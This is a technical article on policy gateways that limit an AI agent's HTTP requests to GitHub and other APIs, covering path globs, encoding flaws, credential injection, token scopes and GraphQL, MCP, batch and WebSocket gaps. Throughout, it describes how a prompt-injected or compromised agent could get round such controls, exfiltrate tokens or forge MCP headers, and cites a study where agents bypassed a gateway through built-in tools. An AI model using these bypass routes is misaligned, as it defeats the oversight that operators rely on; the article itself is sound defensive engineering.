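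Suppose the administrator wants the triage agent to close duplicate issues. GitHub does this with a PATCH request to the issue's path, so the administrator adds this rule to the OpenShell policy:

```
- allow:
    method: PATCH
    path: "/repos/acme/widgets/issues/*"
```

The administrator meant `*` to stand for an issue number. But comment 52 is at `/repos/acme/widgets/issues/comments/52`, and in OpenShell `*` also matches `comments/52`. The rule therefore lets the agent rewrite comments, including other people's if the token permits it.

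The next table shows how the three products treat this pattern and another from NVIDIA's deny rules. A request must match the whole pattern.

| Pattern | Path in the request | OpenShell | Docker | Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| /repos/acme/widgets/issues/* | /repos/acme/widgets/issues/1347 | Match | Match | Match |
| /repos/acme/widgets/issues/* | /repos/acme/widgets/issues/comments/52 | Match | No match | Match |
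| /repos/*/rulesets | /repos/acme/widgets/rulesets | Match | No match | No match |

The last row shows why copying rules between products is risky. In NVIDIA's pattern, one asterisk matches both the owner and the repository, as in "acme/widgets". Docker would accept the same pattern as a deny rule, but the rule would never match a real repository's rulesets. If another rule allowed the host, the agent could create rulesets, and no error would warn the administrator. In Docker, the pattern has to be `/repos/*/*/rulesets`.

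Even in OpenShell, the pattern doesn't match the path of an individual ruleset, because the pattern ends at `rulesets` and GitHub adds an identifying number after that. To protect existing rulesets, an administrator needs a second deny rule ending in `/rulesets/*`.

OpenShell's globs accept character classes, which can narrow the PATCH rule. The class `[0-9]` matches one digit, so the pattern `/repos/acme/widgets/issues/[0-9]*` requires a digit after "issues/", which rules out "comments/52". The asterisk can still cross a later slash, so the pattern also matches anything below an issue's path.

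An asterisk that replaces only part of a name can also match more than intended. In OpenShell, `/repos/acme/widgets*` matches everything in both acme/widgets and a repository called acme/widgets-internal. Coder avoids this by requiring an asterisk to replace a whole path segment.

The meaning of `*` can vary even within one product. According to NVIDIA, in OpenShell's patterns for program files, `*` matches one part of a file path and `**` matches any depth, as in Docker's URL patterns. In OpenShell's host patterns for middleware (extra processing steps for permitted requests), `*` matches exactly one label of a host name, such as "api". The safest way to check a rule is to send a request it should refuse and see whether the gateway refuses it.

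### Conditions on the query string

A rule that checks only the path allows any query string. This is usually harmless for the triage agent, which uses queries to ask for a second page of issues or only the open ones. But some parameters change what the agent can reach. When it reads a source file from GitHub, the "ref" parameter selects the branch, and an administrator might want to keep the agent away from a branch with an unpublished security fix.

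OpenShell and Docker both accept conditions on query parameters. This OpenShell rule allows the agent to read files only from the branch called main:

```
- allow:
    method: GET
    path: "/repos/acme/widgets/contents/*"
    query:
      ref: "main"
```

OpenShell compares values after decoding them, and the comparison is case-sensitive. A condition can also list several alternatives, and each can contain wildcards.

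In Docker, the equivalent entry is `ref=main`. Docker matches a request only if it includes every parameter the rule lists, so a request without `ref` would fail to match, even though GitHub would have used the default branch, which is main in many repositories.

A query string can contain the same parameter twice, and services differ in which value they use. If the gateway checked only the first "ref" and the service used only the last, the service would use a value the gateway hadn't checked. OpenShell requires every value of a repeated parameter to match, so a request that passes is acceptable whichever value the service uses.

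### Why gateway and service must read the same path

The same problem arises with the path, because a client can write one path in several ways. Percent-encoding replaces a character with a percent sign and two hexadecimal digits, so a space becomes %20. Clients need it for characters that a URL can't contain directly, but they can encode ordinary letters too. A path can also include dot segments, in which one dot means the current level and two dots mean the level above, as in a file system. Many servers treat two slashes in a row as one.

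A service usually converts variant spellings of a path into a standard form before it looks up the resource. If the gateway compares its rules with the original text, the gateway and the service may interpret the same request differently, which engineers call a parser differential. An agent could then write a path that matches an allow rule as text but leads to a different resource after the service converts it.

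OpenShell had this flaw until April. Its developer johntmyers (2026) explains in *fix(sandbox): canonicalize HTTP request-targets before L7 policy evaluation* that the proxy compared its rules with the unconverted path and then sent that same path to the service. A compromised agent could get around any path rule that allowed something on the host. The gateway can prevent this by converting the path once, checking the converted form against the rules and sending exactly that form to the service.

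The last of those steps is easy to miss. The first version of the fix performed every step for HTTPS requests, but for plain HTTP requests it checked the converted path and forwarded the original. A reviewer noticed the gap and pointed out that all 24 new tests covered the conversion function by itself, so none of them checked what the service received. johntmyers corrected the code and added tests of the outgoing request before merging the change on 21 April.

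OpenShell now decodes characters that didn't need encoding, resolves dot segments and merges repeated slashes. It refuses paths that it can't convert confidently, such as those that contain control characters or use dot segments to climb above the top level. It refuses them even in audit mode, which otherwise logs violations and forwards the requests. The reasoning is that audit mode is for adjusting a policy, which has nothing to do with whether a path is malformed.

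Encoded slashes are harder to handle because some services use them legitimately. GitLab, another host for software projects, identifies a project in its API by a single segment such as `group%2Fproject`, where `%2F` stands for a slash. Decoding the slash would split the segment in two and could change which resource the path refers to, but leaving it encoded is dangerous if the service decodes it. OpenShell rejects encoded slashes by default. For GitLab or the npm package registry, an administrator can set `allow_encoded_slash` to true on that endpoint, and OpenShell then leaves the slash encoded.

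This default can also block harmless requests. Many projects use labels such as "kind/bug", and a client that requests such a label from GitHub by name will normally encode the slash. OpenShell would reject the request even if a rule allowed the agent to read labels. Before turning on the exception, the administrator should check how the service handles an encoded slash.

Docker doesn't allow percent-encoding, repeated slashes, a trailing slash or a dot segment in a local rule's path. This keeps an administrator from writing a pattern that would never match a path in standard form.

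A gateway can't account for every difference in how services interpret paths. Some services, for example, ignore case in parts of a path, although the HTTP standard treats paths as case-sensitive. Under an allow-list, an unfamiliar spelling normally matches no rule, so the gateway refuses the request. A deny rule can also fail to match that spelling, which lets the request through, so these differences matter more in a policy that allows a host broadly and then denies parts of it.

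### Redirects

A service can answer a request with a redirect, a response that directs the client to another URL. The client then sends a new request, and the gateway checks it against the rules. Permission for the original request doesn't carry over, even if the client reuses the connection.

If the maintainers rename acme/widgets to acme/gadgets, GitHub's API redirects requests for the old name to a URL whose path begins with /repositories/ and identifies the repository by number. The triage agent's rules all begin with /repos/acme/widgets, so the gateway blocks the redirected request and the agent stops working until the administrator updates the policy.

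A redirect can also lead to another host. For example, GitHub answers a request for a repository archive with a redirect to codeload.github.com. If the allow-list doesn't include that host, the agent receives the redirect but can't download the archive.

A redirect may also change the method. Many clients turn a POST into a GET after some kinds of redirect, while other kinds require them to keep the method, so the gateway has to check the method of the new request it receives. This assumes the gateway passes redirects back to the client. If it follows them itself, it has to check each new URL against the rules before contacting it.

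### Fetching and pushing with git

Git shows most clearly why a rule needs the path as well as the method. The triage agent has no access to github.com, where git connects. Suppose the administrator now wants to let it download a copy of the code and search it, but not upload changes. Over HTTPS, each operation takes two main requests:

| Operation | Request | Path on github.com |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch | GET | /acme/widgets.git/info/refs?service=git-upload-pack |
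| Fetch | POST | /acme/widgets.git/git-upload-pack |
| Push | GET | /acme/widgets.git/info/refs?service=git-receive-pack |
| Push | POST | /acme/widgets.git/git-receive-pack |

The names describe what the server does. It uploads a pack of code to the client during a fetch and receives one during a push.

The GET request retrieves the list of branches, and the POST request starts the transfer. A fetch changes nothing in the repository, but Git uses POST for it because the client has to send a list of what it needs and what it already has.

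A rule on the method alone can't separate a git fetch from a push, because both use POST. If the rule refuses POST, the agent can't fetch, so a read-only preset on github.com breaks even `git clone`. If it allows POST, the agent can push whenever its credential permits. A rule on the path can separate them. NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference*, from an early release of OpenShell, allows GET on `/**/info/refs*` and POST on `/**/git-upload-pack`, but only for the git program. No rule covers `git-receive-pack`, which pushes need, so OpenShell refuses them.

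NVIDIA's patterns allow git to fetch from any repository on github.com. For the triage agent, the administrator can replace the opening `/**` with `/acme/widgets.git`. GitHub also accepts the address without ".git", so the policy needs a second pair of rules if the agent uses that form. Shortening both prefixes to `/acme/widgets*` would again match acme/widgets-internal.

NVIDIA's GET rule puts no condition on the query string, so it allows the first request of a push. The agent can then read the list of branches that GitHub prepares for a push, but the POST that would send the code fails. To block that first request too, an administrator can require the query parameter "service" to equal "git-upload-pack".

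These rules cover only git over HTTPS. Git can also use SSH, an encrypted protocol with no HTTP methods or paths, so the administrator has to block SSH by host and port. The rules also do not affect the PUT request in NVIDIA's tutorial that writes a file through api.github.com.

### A policy for the triage agent

The administrator now has what is needed to write the policy. This version leaves out git and the closing of duplicates, and gives the agent only the reads and the one write from the original job:

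```
network_policies:
  triage:
    name: triage
    endpoints:
      - host: api.github.com
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        rules:
          - allow:
              method: GET
              path: "/repos/acme/widgets/issues"
          - allow:
              method: GET
              path: "/repos/acme/widgets/issues/*"
          - allow:
              method: GET
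              path: "/repos/acme/widgets/contents/*"
          - allow:
              method: POST
              path: "/repos/acme/widgets/issues/[0-9]*/comments"
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/curl
```

The list of issues and a single issue need separate rules, because a pattern ending in `/issues/*` requires a slash after "issues", which the list's path doesn't have. The asterisk also matches slashes, so the GET rules can use it to cover files in any folder and the comments on each issue. The POST pattern requires a digit after "issues/" and "comments" at the end.

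Suppose curl sends the following requests to api.github.com. The paths are shortened here, with "…" standing for /repos/acme/widgets.

| Request | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GET …/issues?state=open&page=2 | Allow | The rule for the issue list has no condition on the query |
| GET …/issues/1347/comments | Allow | The asterisk crosses the slash after 1347 |
| POST …/issues/1347/comments | Allow | The path has a digit after "issues/" and ends in "/comments" |
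| POST …/issues | Refuse | The policy allows only GET on the issue list, so the agent can't open an issue |
| POST …/issues/1347/labels | Refuse | The path doesn't end in "/comments" |
| PATCH …/issues/comments/52 | Refuse | No rule allows PATCH |
| PUT …/pulls/1350/merge | Refuse | No rule allows PUT |
| GET …/contents/docs%2Fsetup.md | Refuse | OpenShell rejects the encoded slash before it compares any rule |
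| POST /repos/mallory/notes/issues/1/comments | Refuse | The path names another repository |

The request for docs%2Fsetup.md is legitimate, and the agent can succeed by using an ordinary slash in the path. A planted instruction might produce a request like the one to mallory/notes, with project data in the comment. Both a list of allowed hosts and the "read-write" preset would have let that request through.

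In Docker, the administrator can write the same policy as two HTTP rules. One allows GET on three patterns: `/repos/acme/widgets/issues`, `/repos/acme/widgets/issues/**` and `/repos/acme/widgets/contents/**`. The other allows POST on `/repos/acme/widgets/issues/*/comments`, where the asterisk matches a single path segment.

A Docker rule applies each of its methods to each of its paths, so a single rule with both methods and all four patterns would also allow POST on the issue list and on everything below it. The agent could then open new issues, add labels and assign people to issues.

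## Who holds the credential, and what the service's own permissions add

The request that posts the triage agent's comment on issue 1347 carries a GitHub token in its Authorization header. If the agent can read that token, the gateway's rules restrict its use only in requests that go through the gateway. A planted instruction could make the agent post the token in a comment, and anyone who copied it could then send requests from a computer without the gateway.

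Credential injection removes this weakness by keeping the token at the gateway, which adds it to permitted requests. GitHub then also checks each request against the token's own permissions.

### How the gateway adds the token

NVIDIA's *Providers* describes how OpenShell injects credentials. For the triage agent, it works like this:

1. The administrator gives the token to OpenShell, which stores it outside the sandbox.
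2. When the sandbox starts, OpenShell sets the environment variable GITHUB_TOKEN to a placeholder, a piece of text that is useless as a credential.
3. The agent runs curl, which puts the placeholder in the Authorization header and sends the POST request.
4. The gateway decrypts the request and checks the program, host, method and path against the policy.
5. If the policy allows the request, the gateway checks that this token may go to this host, port and path.
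6. The gateway replaces the placeholder with the token and forwards the request to GitHub.

A refused request never contains the token. The gateway also rejects a request if its placeholder is malformed, unknown or expired.

Some gateways don't need a placeholder. In Permit's *Credentials & Connections*, the administrator writes a template such as "Bearer {secret}", and the proxy builds the header. Infisical, which makes software for storing secrets, supports both methods in its *Agent Proxy*. A placeholder may have to look like a real key. The credential proxy in varlock, a tool that supplies secrets to programs, accepts custom placeholders because the client library for Stripe, a payments company, checks a key's format before using it.

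The gateway can inject a credential only into traffic it can read. OpenShell therefore rejects a policy that attaches a credential to a host and port with decryption turned off, unless the administrator sets `allow_uninspected_credentials`.

An agent might also send a credential that the gateway didn't supply, such as a key that an attacker included in an issue. The request would then go to a permitted host but use the attacker's account. A gateway that always overwrites the Authorization header prevents this for services that read the key from that header. A gateway that only replaces a placeholder doesn't change other keys, so an administrator should test how it handles a request that contains one.

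### What an agent can do without the key

If a gap in the firewall lets the agent connect directly to GitHub and send DELETE to /repos/acme/widgets, GitHub rejects the request because it contains only the placeholder key. Injection thus protects the path rules against many ways of bypassing the gateway, since the gateway adds the real key only to requests it has checked against those rules.

The agent can still make any request that needs no key, such as reading public pages or sending an attacker's server the source code it has already read. The administrator therefore still has to block direct connections.

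The sandbox must not contain another working credential. GitHub's command-line tool may have saved a login there, or a developer may have copied an SSH key into the container. An agent could also create a credential. GitHub lets an administrator add a deploy key, an SSH key for a single repository, by sending POST to /repos/acme/widgets/keys. If the injected token had admin rights and the gateway allowed that request, the agent could register its own key and push code without the token over any SSH connection it could open.

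Credential injection alone does not limit what the agent can do through the gateway. If the gateway adds an admin's token to every request for api.github.com, the agent can delete a repository without holding the token. Isorun's *Endpoint Rules* adds method and path rules for this reason. In its example, an agent's OpenAI key works for POST requests to /v1/chat/completions but not for DELETE requests under /v1/admin.

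### Binding a credential to its destination

An agent could try to extract the token by sending its placeholder to a server that records incoming headers. Gateways prevent this by binding each credential to particular destinations.

Permit binds credentials to host patterns and recommends exact names, because an asterisk in a pattern also matches dots. An administrator might write `api.*` to match api.stripe.com, but the pattern also matches api.mallory.example. If a rule using that credential allowed api.mallory.example, the proxy would send the Stripe key there.

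OpenShell binds credentials to a host, port and path, and checks this binding separately from the network policy. A request must pass both checks. The built-in GitHub profile covers api.github.com and github.com on port 443. If the policy also lets the agent upload files to uploads.example.com, the agent can connect to that host, but a request there with the placeholder for the GitHub credential gets status 403 and the reason `credential_endpoint_mismatch`.

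Binding a credential to a path is useful when several applications share a host. NVIDIA's *Providers v2* shows a profile that limits a credential to paths under /v1/ on one host. A company could use the same setting to keep its billing system's key from being sent to a wiki at another path on the same server.

### Signing requests to AWS

For Amazon Web Services (AWS), the gateway can't just replace a placeholder. An AWS client normally keeps its secret key and uses it to sign each request, following a scheme called Signature Version 4. The scheme uses HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short code that is infeasible to compute without the key:

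```
k1 = HMAC("AWS4" + secret, date)
k2 = HMAC(k1, region)
k3 = HMAC(k2, service)
k4 = HMAC(k3, "aws4_request")
signature = HMAC(k4, timestamp + scope + hash of the request)
```

The hash covers the method, path, query string, selected headers and usually the body. If the agent's software signs with a placeholder key, its signature won't match the one AWS computes with the real key, and AWS rejects the request. The gateway therefore has to replace the agent's signature with its own. It must sign after converting the path to standard form, because any later change to the path would invalidate the signature.

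NVIDIA's OpenShell can hold a request body of up to 10 MiB in memory and include its hash in the signature. It can also stream the body, which is better for large uploads but leaves their contents out of the signature.

OpenShell and Permit can obtain temporary AWS keys by assuming a role, an AWS identity with its own access policy. In Permit, these keys last between 15 minutes and 12 hours. The administrator can limit both the role's permissions in AWS and the agent's requests at the gateway.

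### When a response contains the secret

Injection controls where the gateway sends a secret, but the service could include the secret in its response. For example, a debugging endpoint might return all the headers it received, and an agent that can call that endpoint with the injected secret can read it in the reply.

Some gateways search responses for the secret and remove it. Permit does this by default, but calls it a best-effort measure. According to its documentation, varlock checks only uncompressed text of up to 2 MB and looks for exact copies, so it misses a secret that the service has shortened or encoded differently. The agent can also avoid the check by asking for a compressed response. NVIDIA's proxy does not rewrite response content.

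varlock's developers say that real APIs rarely return credentials, and they advise users to bind a secret only to hosts they trust not to return it. Path rules help here because the administrator can leave out endpoints that echo requests or create new keys. A filter that looks for the injected secret won't recognize a key the service has just created.

### Short-lived tokens as an alternative

An agent could instead hold a real token that expires within minutes. Credential Broker 4 Agents, an internet draft that Kenneth Hartman published in March 2026, recommends giving the agent a short-lived, narrowly scoped token and using injection by a proxy as the fallback. Posta, whose company sells a gateway that injects credentials, discusses the draft in *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents* and argues that injection should be the first choice and short-lived tokens the fallback.

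The disagreement depends largely on whether a thief can use the token. Under a standard called DPoP, a client proves with each request that it holds a private key tied to the token, so a copied token is useless without that key. But the service has to check the proof, and Posta writes that GitHub's personal access tokens and most others don't support this. For those services, a stolen short-lived token still works until it expires. His argument is persuasive for GitHub, but it would weaken if more services adopted such checks.

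Injection also concentrates the risk of token theft in one place. Posta acknowledges that a gateway holding every user's tokens becomes a valuable target, and the draft rates a compromise of the broker as critical. Permit encrypts stored credentials only if the administrator turns on its key vault. A gateway can reduce the risk of theft by injecting short-lived tokens, which combines the two approaches.

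### What the service can check

When the triage agent tries to edit comment 52, the gateway can check the request's method, PATCH, and its path, which ends in /issues/comments/52. GitHub stores the comment, so it can also check who wrote it and what the agent's account may do in that repository.

The administrator may want the agent to edit its own comments but not other people's. A path rule can't express this, because the path doesn't identify the comment's author. GitHub can enforce it if the agent has its own account without write access to the code, since such an account can edit only its own comments. The administrator then adds PATCH requests for comments to the gateway's allow-list and relies on GitHub to check authorship.

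Cloud services can make similar checks. An AWS policy can let a role read only stored files with a particular tag, whereas a gateway has the file's path but not its tags. A service also applies its permissions wherever a request comes from, including an MCP server whose requests bypass the gateway.

If a service offers a token narrow enough for the job, that token is the better control. GitHub (2022) introduced fine-grained personal access tokens with more than 50 separate permissions, so a user could, for example, create a token that can only read issues. Developers can find out which permissions an app needs from the X-Accepted-GitHub-Permissions header in GitHub's REST API responses.

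### One GitHub permission, endpoint by endpoint

The triage agent needs to read issues and comment on them, so its token needs the Issues permission with write access, limited to acme/widgets, and the Contents permission with read access for source files. The Issues permission covers much more than comments. GitHub's reference lists the token permissions next to each endpoint.

The table shows some of the endpoints that Issues write access opens and how the gateway policy from the previous section treats them. "…" stands for /repos/acme/widgets.

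| Operation | Method and path | Token | Gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| List issues | GET …/issues | Allow | Allow |
| Read an issue | GET …/issues/1347 | Allow | Allow |
| Comment on an issue | POST …/issues/1347/comments | Allow | Allow |
| Open an issue | POST …/issues | Allow | Refuse |
| Edit or close an issue | PATCH …/issues/1347 | Allow | Refuse |
| Lock its discussion | PUT …/issues/1347/lock | Allow | Refuse |
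| Replace its labels | PUT …/issues/1347/labels | Allow | Refuse |
| Assign people to it | POST …/issues/1347/assignees | Allow | Refuse |
| Edit a comment | PATCH …/issues/comments/52 | Allow | Refuse |
| Delete a comment | DELETE …/issues/comments/52 | Allow | Refuse |
| Delete a label | DELETE …/labels/bug | Allow | Refuse |
| Delete a milestone | DELETE …/milestones/3 | Allow | Refuse |

"Allow" in the token column means the token has the required permission. The account behind it must also have the necessary rights in the repository.

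The gateway's path rules are much narrower than the token's permissions here, because the only write they allow is posting comments. An agent that misunderstood its task could use this token to delete every label in the project, and GitHub has no smaller permission that covers only posting comments.

For other requests, the gateway's rules add little. The token can't merge a pull request because it lacks write access to Contents, and it can't delete the repository or change its settings because it lacks the Administration permission. The gateway also blocks these requests, but that would matter only if somebody later gave the token more permissions.

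A token's restrictions may not fully apply to public repositories. In the GitHub discussion *Fine-grained PAT with "read-only" Issues permissions can still create issues*, users report that a token with only read access to issues can open new ones in public repositories. haulos.pages.dev's *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access* warns that the credentials of GitHub Apps, GitHub's accounts for automated tools, don't limit access to public repositories, so any public repository could receive stolen data. These claims come from users, not GitHub's documentation, but an administrator can easily test them. If they are right, limiting the token to acme/widgets doesn't stop the agent from posting in mallory/notes, but the path rule does.

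### When the token allows more than the job

Many agents run with a broader token. GitHub's older "classic" tokens use OAuth scopes, which are permissions covering whole groups of operations. To comment on issues in a private repository, a classic token needs the `repo` scope. That scope also allows pushing code, and it applies to every repository the user can access. When fine-grained tokens appeared, GitHub said they didn't yet work with its GraphQL API or a few other endpoints, so some users had to keep their classic tokens. Other people connect an agent with their own login because it is quick.

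In these cases the gateway can add limits that the token lacks. If an organization's owner lends the triage agent a personal token, the agent's requests through the gateway still have to match the four rules. But the token keeps its full permissions outside the gateway, so the limits hold only if the gateway injects the token and the agent can't obtain it.

Even carefully designed permissions can be too coarse. Stripe's restricted keys let an account owner choose no access, read access or write access for each type of resource. A key with write access to customer records can delete them as well as create them. A gateway with rules on method and path can allow POST requests to /v1/customers and refuse DELETE requests to the paths below it.

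*GitHub has to change* (2026) describes the same problem with code review. Its author wants a bot to open pull requests but not approve them, because a colleague could pester it into approving a change that needs human attention. The write permission allows both. GitHub can require approval from designated "code owners", so the author works around the problem by putting all the human colleagues in a team and making that team the code owner of every file.

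A gateway could instead refuse POST requests to the reviews endpoint. That would also stop the bot from posting comment-only reviews, since the request body determines whether a review approves the change. The code-owner rule is more precise and also works for requests that don't pass through the gateway.

Sometimes an agent needs limits at both the gateway and GitHub. Suppose a second agent writes code for acme/widgets and pushes it to its own branch. Its token needs write access to Contents, which also lets it merge pull requests. The gateway can block requests to the merge endpoint, but the agent could still push the same changes straight to the main branch. The path of a push request includes the repository but not the branch, so the gateway can't tell a push to main from a push to the agent's own branch. GitHub's branch protection rules can block the push to main and still allow the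 other.

Using both controls also protects against mistakes in either one. A request succeeds only if the gateway's rules, the token's permissions and the account's rights all allow it. If an agent had exploited the path-spelling flaw that OpenShell fixed in April, a narrow token would still have limited what it could do on GitHub.

Another option is to give the agent no write access. GitHub Agentic Workflows, GitHub's system for running agents on repositories, gives an agent read-only permissions by default. A separate job carries out the agent's writes through "safe outputs", a list of operations such as adding a comment. This suits the triage agent, since it needs only one kind of write, but the owner has to run the agent inside GitHub's system.

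### Checking who asked

Neither the token nor the path shows which person asked the agent to act. If several people talk to the triage agent in a shared chat, GitHub and the gateway receive the same request whether the repository's owner or a stranger asked for it.

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) proposes a gateway that makes this distinction. It checks tool calls, such as a request to run a shell command, instead of HTTP methods and paths. The gateway runs on a separate host that the agent can't access and keeps both the policy and the credentials there, so a compromised agent can't rewrite its own rules.

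Each user has a secret key, which their software uses to sign every message with an HMAC over the user's identity, the session, a hash of the text, a random number and the time. By default, the gateway rejects messages whose timestamp is off by more than 300 seconds, and it accepts each random number only once, so nobody can replay an old message. Every tool call must cite the latest verified message in the session. The gateway then applies the rules for the user who sent that message, checking the user's role, the call's arguments and how often the tool has run. Text in an issue that claims to come from the owner has no effect on this check.

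Kodathala first tested 15 language models without the gateway. Each model faced each of eight attacks five times, and failed an attack if it made the dangerous call at least once. Claude Fable 5 refused all eight. Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive model, refused four, and Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused three. A provider's limits cut one other model's test to four attacks, of which it refused one. With the gateway, no dangerous call reached its tool.

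That last result is less impressive than it sounds, because the policy reserved the dangerous tools for owners and the experiment identified the caller as a non-owner, so the gateway was bound to block every call. Kodathala concedes this but argues that the useful finding is that the gateway blocked calls consistently across models whose own refusals varied widely.

A comparison on nine cases from an earlier study of agent failures gives a better idea of what identity adds. The full design blocked all nine, while a version that checked only the arguments of each call blocked four. In the other five, someone impersonated the owner and used an ordinary tool, which the reduced version could only allow for everyone or for no one. Kodathala wrote the reduced version as a stand-in for a competing design and did not run the competitor's software.

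The gateway also blocked legitimate work when tested on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents that use tools. It allowed payments only to known recipients, so it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new one. Two models completed all the ordinary tasks without the gateway but only 80% with it. The gateway also blocked seven calls that would have served the attacker, including payments and password changes. However, no attack succeeded even without a defence, so the test shows the harm to ordinary tasks more clearly than the benefit. Identity checks played no part here, since the calls prompted by the planted instructions carried the real user's authority.

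Kodathala reports that a decision takes at most 0.03 milliseconds. That figure almost certainly excludes the trip to a separate host, which alone would normally take longer.

The greatest practical weakness is that the agent may have another way to perform the same action. In tests with two agent programs, Kodathala left their built-in shell, file and web tools turned on, and the model used those, bypassing the gateway entirely. He suggests checking for such tools automatically and confining the agent to a network whose only exit is the gateway. His strongest remedy is credential injection, because a built-in tool that bypasses the gateway then has no credential to use. None of the experiments measures how much protection the injection provides.

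## Requests whose method and path do not show what they do

The triage agent's four rules work because GitHub's REST API gives each operation its own combination of method and path. GitHub runs a second API on the same host, where almost every request has the same method and path. Only the request body determines whether a request to this API reads an issue or deletes a comment.

### One path for the whole of GraphQL

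GraphQL is a language for requesting data from an API. The client writes a short text describing what it wants, puts it in the request body and sends it to a single address. A text that begins with "query" reads data, and one that begins with "mutation" changes it. The triage agent could read issue 1347 like this (the client wraps the text in JSON, omitted here):

```
POST /graphql HTTP/1.1
Host: api.github.com

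query {
  repository(owner: "acme", name: "widgets") {
    issue(number: 1347) { title body }
  }
}
```

It could delete somebody's comment like this:

```
POST /graphql HTTP/1.1
Host: api.github.com

mutation {
  deleteIssueComment(input: {id: "IC_example52"}) { clientMutationId }
}
```

According to GitHub's *Forming calls with GraphQL*, every operation uses the same address, and queries and mutations are both sent by POST. Clients use GET only to request a description of the API itself. A gateway that checks only the method and path must therefore allow all the GraphQL operations sent by POST or none of them.

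The triage agent's policy has no rule for /graphql, so the gateway refuses both requests. But suppose the administrator wants the agent to use gh instead of curl. Many gh commands use GraphQL, including the one that lists issues, so the administrator allows POST on /graphql. The agent can now use GraphQL for operations that the REST rules refuse:

| What the agent tries to do | REST request, refused | GraphQL mutation, allowed |
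|---|---|---|
| Delete somebody's comment | DELETE /repos/acme/widgets/issues/comments/52 | deleteIssueComment |
| Close an issue | PATCH /repos/acme/widgets/issues/1347 | closeIssue |
| Merge a pull request | PUT /repos/acme/widgets/pulls/1350/merge | mergePullRequest |
| Archive the repository | PATCH /repos/acme/widgets | archiveRepository |
| Comment in another repository | POST /repos/mallory/notes/issues/1/comments | addComment |

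Merging has been possible this way since 2018, when GitHub announced it in *Preview more complete workflows for Pull Requests in GraphQL*. GitHub still checks the token and the account, so the triage agent's token can't merge or archive anything, but its Issues permission lets it delete comments and close issues. If the agent had an owner's personal token, the one new rule would allow every operation in the table except where GitHub's own branch rules blocked it.

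OpenShell's "read-write" preset has this gap because it allows POST on every path. The preset blocks DELETE requests, but an agent can still delete a comment with a POST to /graphql. NVIDIA's example policy adds deny rules for reviewing pull requests, but an agent can still submit a review through a GraphQL mutation. An administrator who allows broad access to a host should either deny /graphql or write rules that check the request body.

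### Every MCP tool at one path

JSON-RPC is a convention for calling another program's functions over a network. The client sends a JSON message that contains the function's name in a field called "method", which is unrelated to the HTTP method, and the arguments in a field called "params". MCP uses JSON-RPC for its messages between agents and tool servers. If the triage agent used an MCP server at mcp.example.com, it might merge a pull request like this:

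```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: mcp.example.com
Content-Type: application/json

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "merge_pull_request",
            "arguments": {"owner": "acme", "repo": "widgets",
                          "pullNumber": 1350}}}
```

To post a comment, the agent would send another POST to /mcp with a different tool name and arguments. A rule that allows POST on /mcp therefore allows every tool on the server, including any its operator adds later.

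The MCP specification of 28 July 2026 copies some of this information into HTTP headers. InfoQ's *MCP Goes Stateless* (2026) reports that two new required headers let a gateway route, throttle and meter traffic without reading the body. Mcp-Method repeats the JSON-RPC method, and Mcp-Name repeats the tool's name. A gateway that can match headers could apparently allow only requests whose Mcp-Name is "add_issue_comment".

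Checking only the header is weak because the agent writes both the header and the body. Posta (2026), in *MCP goes stateless with headers. Do you need an MCP-native data plane?*, gives the example of a support agent that is allowed to use only a harmless tool called echo. Following a planted instruction, the agent puts "echo" in the header and "printEnv" in the body. A gateway that reads only the header forwards the request, and the server runs printEnv, which returns the server's environment variables and any secrets in them.

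*HTTP Standardization*, the Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced the headers, requires any server that processes the body to reject a request whose headers and body disagree. It also tells servers and intermediaries not to trust header values for security-sensitive decisions. A rule on Mcp-Name thus depends on the server to compare the header with the body, which a server that follows an older version of the protocol doesn't have to do. The proposal advises gateways whose rules use the headers to reject requests that declare such a version.

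Posta's article promotes agentgateway, a gateway that reads the body. His demonstration shows agentgateway rejecting the forged request, but doesn't show a real server accepting one. Even so, his advice is sound for an administrator who doesn't run the MCP server and so can't be sure that it compares the two names.

### Several operations in one request

Some services accept batches to save clients the time of sending many requests. Microsoft Graph, the API for Microsoft 365, accepts a list of up to 20 requests in one POST:

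```
POST /v1.0/$batch HTTP/1.1
Host: graph.microsoft.com
Content-Type: application/json

{"requests": [
  {"id": "1", "method": "GET",    "url": "/me/messages"},
  {"id": "2", "method": "DELETE", "url": "/me/messages/AAMk52"}
]}
```

Each request in the batch has its own method and path, but both are in the body of the batch request. If the gateway allows POST on the batch path, an agent that is only permitted to read mail can also delete it. OpenShell has no rule type for this kind of batch, so its administrator should leave the batch path off the allow-list. The agent can still send the requests one at a time, which takes longer but lets the gateway check each one against its rules.

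A single GraphQL mutation can contain several operations, so batches need no special path. An agent could post a comment and delete another in the same request. JSON-RPC also lets a client send a list of calls in one request. In both cases, a gateway that reads only the beginning of the body could approve a harmless operation and miss a harmful one after it.

### After a WebSocket opens

A WebSocket is a lasting connection over which a client and a server exchange messages. The client opens it with a GET request to change protocols, and the server agrees with status 101. The messages that follow have no method or path, so a gateway that inspects only HTTP requests checks just the opening GET, which looks harmless. The agent may then be able to place orders or run commands, depending on which messages the service accepts.

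OpenShell has a separate rule type for WebSockets. One rule covers the opening GET request, and another uses an invented method, WEBSOCKET_TEXT, to cover text messages from the client. The second rule matches the path of the opening request, not what the messages contain, so it allows all of a connection's text messages or none. If the messages contain GraphQL, the administrator can write rules for individual operations.

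Clients can also send binary messages, and NVIDIA says OpenShell forwards these without inspecting them. By default, OpenShell rejects them only on connections where it injects a credential. An administrator who relies on message rules for a service without an injected credential should check whether that service accepts binary commands.

### Reads sent as POST and changes sent as GET

Even where each operation has its own path, the method can be misleading. The IETF's specification of QUERY notes that many services use POST for searches, and that someone who doesn't know the service can't tell from such a request that it only reads data. Git's fetch, for example, reads from a repository by sending a POST to git-upload-pack.

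A path rule can allow reads sent by POST if they have their own path. Elasticsearch, a search engine that companies run on their own data, accepts searches by POST at paths ending in `_search`. It deletes whatever matches a search when it receives a POST at a path ending in `_delete_by_query`. Because both requests use POST, the gateway has to distinguish them by path. The administrator has to learn these paths from each service's documentation, because a "read-only" preset will block the searches.

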